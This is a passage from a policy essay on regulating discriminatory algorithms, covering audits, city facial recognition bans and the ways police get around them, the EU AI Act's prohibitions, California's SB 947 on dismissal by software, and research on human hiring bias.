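The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the tech industry, argued in 2023 that audits had become a substitute for stronger rules. Requirements for audits, impact assessments and access to company data make a company inspect, document or disclose something, but they don't forbid any particular use. Large companies can treat them as a routine business expense, and several, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, had launched their own auditing tools. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks.

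AI Now also objected that audits leave much of the work to people with little money. Academics have to find the harm, and the communities most affected have to give up their time to advise on it, while the company keeps selling the product.

The most basic objection is that auditors assume the system should exist. Suppose police scan the faces of 100,000 people a day at a railway station, and the software wrongly matches one person in 10,000, whatever their race or sex. The police would stop about ten innocent people a day and could keep a record of where everyone else had gone. A bias audit would detect neither wrong, because it looks for differences between groups and both wrongs would affect every group equally.

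*Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), an essay published by a machine-learning conference, focuses more on what happens after an audit. A company can cite the audit in court, reassure its staff with it and tell regulators that somebody has already checked. If the audit finds bias, usually nothing forces the company to act, and the essay calls the result "accountability theater". Its examples are less reliable than its argument. For instance, it says Amazon kept using its biased recruiting tool in a different role, but Brookings reported that Amazon shut the tool down.

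Neither AI Now nor the essay sets out a detailed ban. AI Now prefers "bright-line rules", meaning clear prohibitions that a regulator can check a company against. The essay argues that the people affected by a system should have the power to refuse it. AI Now was wary of such participation, because a company can consult people, ignore them and still cite their involvement as a sign of legitimacy. This happened to Amsterdam's welfare recipients when their council asked the city to abandon Smart Check and the city carried on testing it, which a veto would have prevented.

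### Searches borrowed from other agencies

In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police from using face recognition, a year after *Gender Shades* drew attention to errors on darker-skinned faces. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for bans, according to a trade group's count that MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post.

Many of these bans covered only a city's own use of the software. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get results from someone else. Pittsburgh's ban exempts technology that another government body runs. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, called it "window dressing". In Madison, Wisconsin, police said they could use matches supplied by businesses.

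Even a ban with no stated exception can be interpreted in different ways. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, thought the city's ban let officers use face recognition matches from businesses and outside agencies. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) read the same ordinance as forbidding officers to spend any working time on face recognition.

Austin's council tried to prevent this. Its 2020 resolution bars city employees from using the technology or "information obtained" from it, except in emergencies that the city manager approves. But between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed police in Leander, a nearby suburb, at least six times to ask for searches. Leander sent results at least seven more times without a clear request. After one search an Austin officer replied "That's him!", and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault.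 Austin's police department said it had never authorised these searches and would review them.

In San Francisco, officers asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the ban, none of which produced a match. The department admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize it.

San Francisco's police department reported five requests in about four years, which is not many for a big-city force. Its officers would probably have run far more searches if they had been free to buy the software, so the ban may have worked fairly well, though the department may not have reported every request.

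### Finding out that somebody broke the ban

San Francisco's police disclosed the five requests because the city requires annual reports on their use of surveillance technology. The Austin searches became public only because journalists obtained emails through public-records requests and confidential sources. So bans are open to the same complaint AI Now makes about audits, that outsiders with few resources have to find the harm.

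Defendants are poorly placed to help enforce a ban. Police usually treat a facial recognition match as a lead rather than evidence, so in most places prosecutors don't have to disclose it. An NBC investigation recounted by The Markup found that arrest reports in Miami, which had no ban, mentioned only "investigative means".

Searches that other agencies run for the police are even harder to trace when the police don't ask for them. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun. A regional intelligence centre, which the ban didn't cover, ran the picture through its software and sent back a name. The police said that they hadn't requested the search and that officers had already recognised him. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police commonly circulated pictures hoping to get such matches. The department's spokesman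 called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

A better ban would require police to record how they identified each suspect and to tell the defence. If judges could also exclude evidence that came from an illegal search, defence lawyers would have a strong reason to look for violations, and officers would risk more than an internal reprimand.

### Bans that didn't last

The New Orleans City Council voted 6–1 in December 2020 to ban police use of face recognition. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that the vote came a month after the newspaper revealed that police were using the software, despite years of denials. In July 2022, after a year with a record number of murders, the council voted 4–2 to reverse the ban, according to CPO Magazine. Officers could then use face recognition to investigate violent crimes if a superior approved.

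Virginia's ban on local police use of face recognition lasted about a year. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the general retreat from such bans to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. San Francisco voters approved a measure in March 2024 that lets police use drones equipped with face recognition, according to SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban* (2024). *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reported that the city's supervisors were due to consider further reducing oversight of surveillance technology.

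New Orleans also shows that a private group can do what the law prevents the police from doing. Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by a former police officer, runs a network of more than 5,000 cameras on private property. About 200 of them scan passers-by for roughly 250 people on the group's "hot lists". Police want some of them, and the founder chose others himself, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

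City officers received live alerts from the network until April 2025, when the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused them because they might violate the city's rules. Project NOLA still sends the department "unsolicited" tips. State police and federal agencies kept receiving alerts, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Ryan Calo, a law professor, compared the arrangement to a "shell game" that could let police get around limits on tracking people without a warrant. Project NOLA's founder, Bryan Lagarde, replied that his system is more accountable than a government one because the people who host the cameras can unplug them.

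That gives a choice to the owner of a bar on Bourbon Street but not to the people walking past it. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned face recognition by the police and in restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. A ban like this would make it much harder to build a network like Project NOLA's. It also draws more opposition. Business groups sought exceptions for banks, hotels and retailers, among others, and Amazon lobbied the city for the first time.

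### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. The bans took effect in February 2025, long before the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of them apply to selling a system as well as using it, which the American city bans generally don't attempt. Four are especially relevant to discrimination:

| Banned practice | What remains legal |
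|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for missing people and certain crime victims, prevention of imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | Software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
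| Inferring emotions at work or in education from faces, voices or other biometric data | Medical and safety uses, and inferring mood from written text |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection of images |

Some of the ban's wording is meant to prevent evasion. Its definition of "live" recognition includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before searching. The ban also covers anyone acting on behalf of the police. It might not cover a group that sends unrequested tips, as Project NOLA does, although European privacy law would restrict such a group separately.

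Other parts are easier to get around. Police who search recorded footage are outside the ban on live recognition and only have to meet the conditions for high-risk systems. The word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction creates a gap like the one in New York's hiring law. A police force could add one fact about a person's past conduct to a personality profile and argue that the ban no longer applied.

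A country must pass a law allowing the exceptions for live recognition before police can use them, and police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start at once, but must ask for approval within 24 hours. Whether these requirements make the exceptions rare will depend on how often judges refuse approval.

Companies that break a ban in the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Jarovsky was writing about an addition to the Act that took effect on December 2, 2026, and bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. But each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies and how heavily, so a police force that breaks the ban on live recognition might pay nothing, as San Francisco's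 did.

There is little public evidence so far that the bans have been enforced. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* in October 2026, some 20 months after the bans began. National authorities may have opened cases on banned practices without announcing them. A law can also work without fines if companies withdraw products in advance, but nobody has counted how many did.

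### Dismissal by software alone

California's SB 947 prohibits employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, but it does not ban the software itself. Governor Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. It does not cover hiring. Newsom had vetoed a 2025 version, partly over its notification rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. Unions sponsored the new bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of the cost and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

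Under the final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), a person must corroborate a decision if the employer relies "primarily" on software. The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", and it lets the reviewer use the same data the software used.

Suppose the parcel company's software recommends dismissing a packer who scans 70 parcels an hour against a target of 90. A manager checks the figure in the scanning records and confirms the dismissal. On a plain reading, this complies with the law. But the records can't show that the packer had a faulty scanner or was slowed by a disability, and the manager doesn't have to ask the packer.

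An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". Another, described in a separate Legislature analysis, required that investigation whenever software merely assisted with a decision. Either draft would have made it much harder to pass off the manager's glance at the records as a review.

The law has one rule that New York's lacks. Once somebody has shown that an employer used software in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. A New York employer can simply declare itself exempt. The dismissed worker also gets a written notice and can ask which of their data the software used, but the notice is due only if the employer relied primarily on software. The employer makes that judgement first, so a worker who gets no notice may never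 suspect there was anything to challenge.

An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If each dismissal counts as one violation, 200 unlawful dismissals would cost $100,000. Paying a manager to click "confirm" 200 times costs far less, so the penalty should lead employers to add a reviewer, but it won't make the reviewer careful.

CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, advises them in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) to have a trained person review each recommendation and to document the review. This is sensible, but a careless review can produce the same paperwork as a careful one. AI Now considered human review "typically superficial" because people tend to defer to the software.

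An inspector could check how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, a careful reviewer would reject about ten out of 200, and a reviewer who rejected none would need to explain why. Inspectors could also insert a few recommendations they knew to be wrong and see whether reviewers caught them.

### Without the tool, people decide

The strongest argument against banning hiring software is that employers would still have to choose among applicants, and people discriminate too. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) tested how large companies treat equally qualified applicants by sending about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US firms. Each applicant was randomly given a distinctively Black or White name, so any consistent difference in the replies had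 to come from how employers reacted to the name.

Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, so a Black name reduced the chance of a reply by roughly 8%. The impact ratio would be about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the experiment isolated the effect of the name. The researchers found no significant average gap between men and women, because companies that favoured men largely offset those that favoured women.

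The experiment did not record whether a person or a program made each decision. Large firms already used software to handle applications, so some of the discrimination may have been automated. The older studies that Brookings cited, which found no fall in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years, are better evidence about human recruiters. Together, the experiment and these studies make it doubtful that banning hiring software would by itself give Black applicants equal treatment.

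A supporter of bans can answer that software spreads one bias more widely. In the experiment, the fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. An applicant treated unfairly by one employer could therefore still get a fair hearing from the next. If both employers buy the same model, the applicant will face the same bias at both. But a vendor can correct a shared model for all its customers at once, whereas there is no known quick way to correct thousands of recruiters.

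### Where the case for a ban is strongest

The argument for a ban applies best where software lets people do something they otherwise couldn't. No police force could employ enough officers to recognise every wanted person on Bourbon Street, so without live face recognition most passers-by would go unidentified. Similarly, people couldn't produce fake sexual images in seconds without software. In these cases a ban prevents the harm instead of handing the decision to a person who may be just as biased.

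Inferring emotions at work is also a good candidate for a ban, because the software may not work. EU lawmakers cited serious doubts about its reliability, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. If it doesn't work, employers lose little by giving it up. California's AB 1883, signed the same day as SB 947, also restricts workplace surveillance that infers emotions.

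The case for a ban is weakest where somebody has to be chosen and the software can be repaired. A hospital with 100 places in a programme for very sick patients has to fill them. The manufacturer of the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied helped build a version with most of the bias removed. It would have had no reason to help if lawmakers had banned the software as soon as the bias came to light. Hiring is similar, although an employer would need better evidence that a hiring tool picks good workers than pymetrics has published.

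Searching for a suspect's face after a crime is a harder case. Under a ban, police would rely more on eyewitnesses, who also misidentify people. But MacMillan counted at least seven innocent Americans who said in lawsuits that police had wrongly arrested them after a face search, and six were Black. Lawmakers could allow these searches only for serious crimes and require other evidence before an arrest. New Orleans had limits of this kind, but its officers still received live alerts that their superintendent thought might be illegal. A complete ban is easier to enforce because any match in a case file is a violation, whereas under a partial ban an inspector has to decide whether each search was justified.
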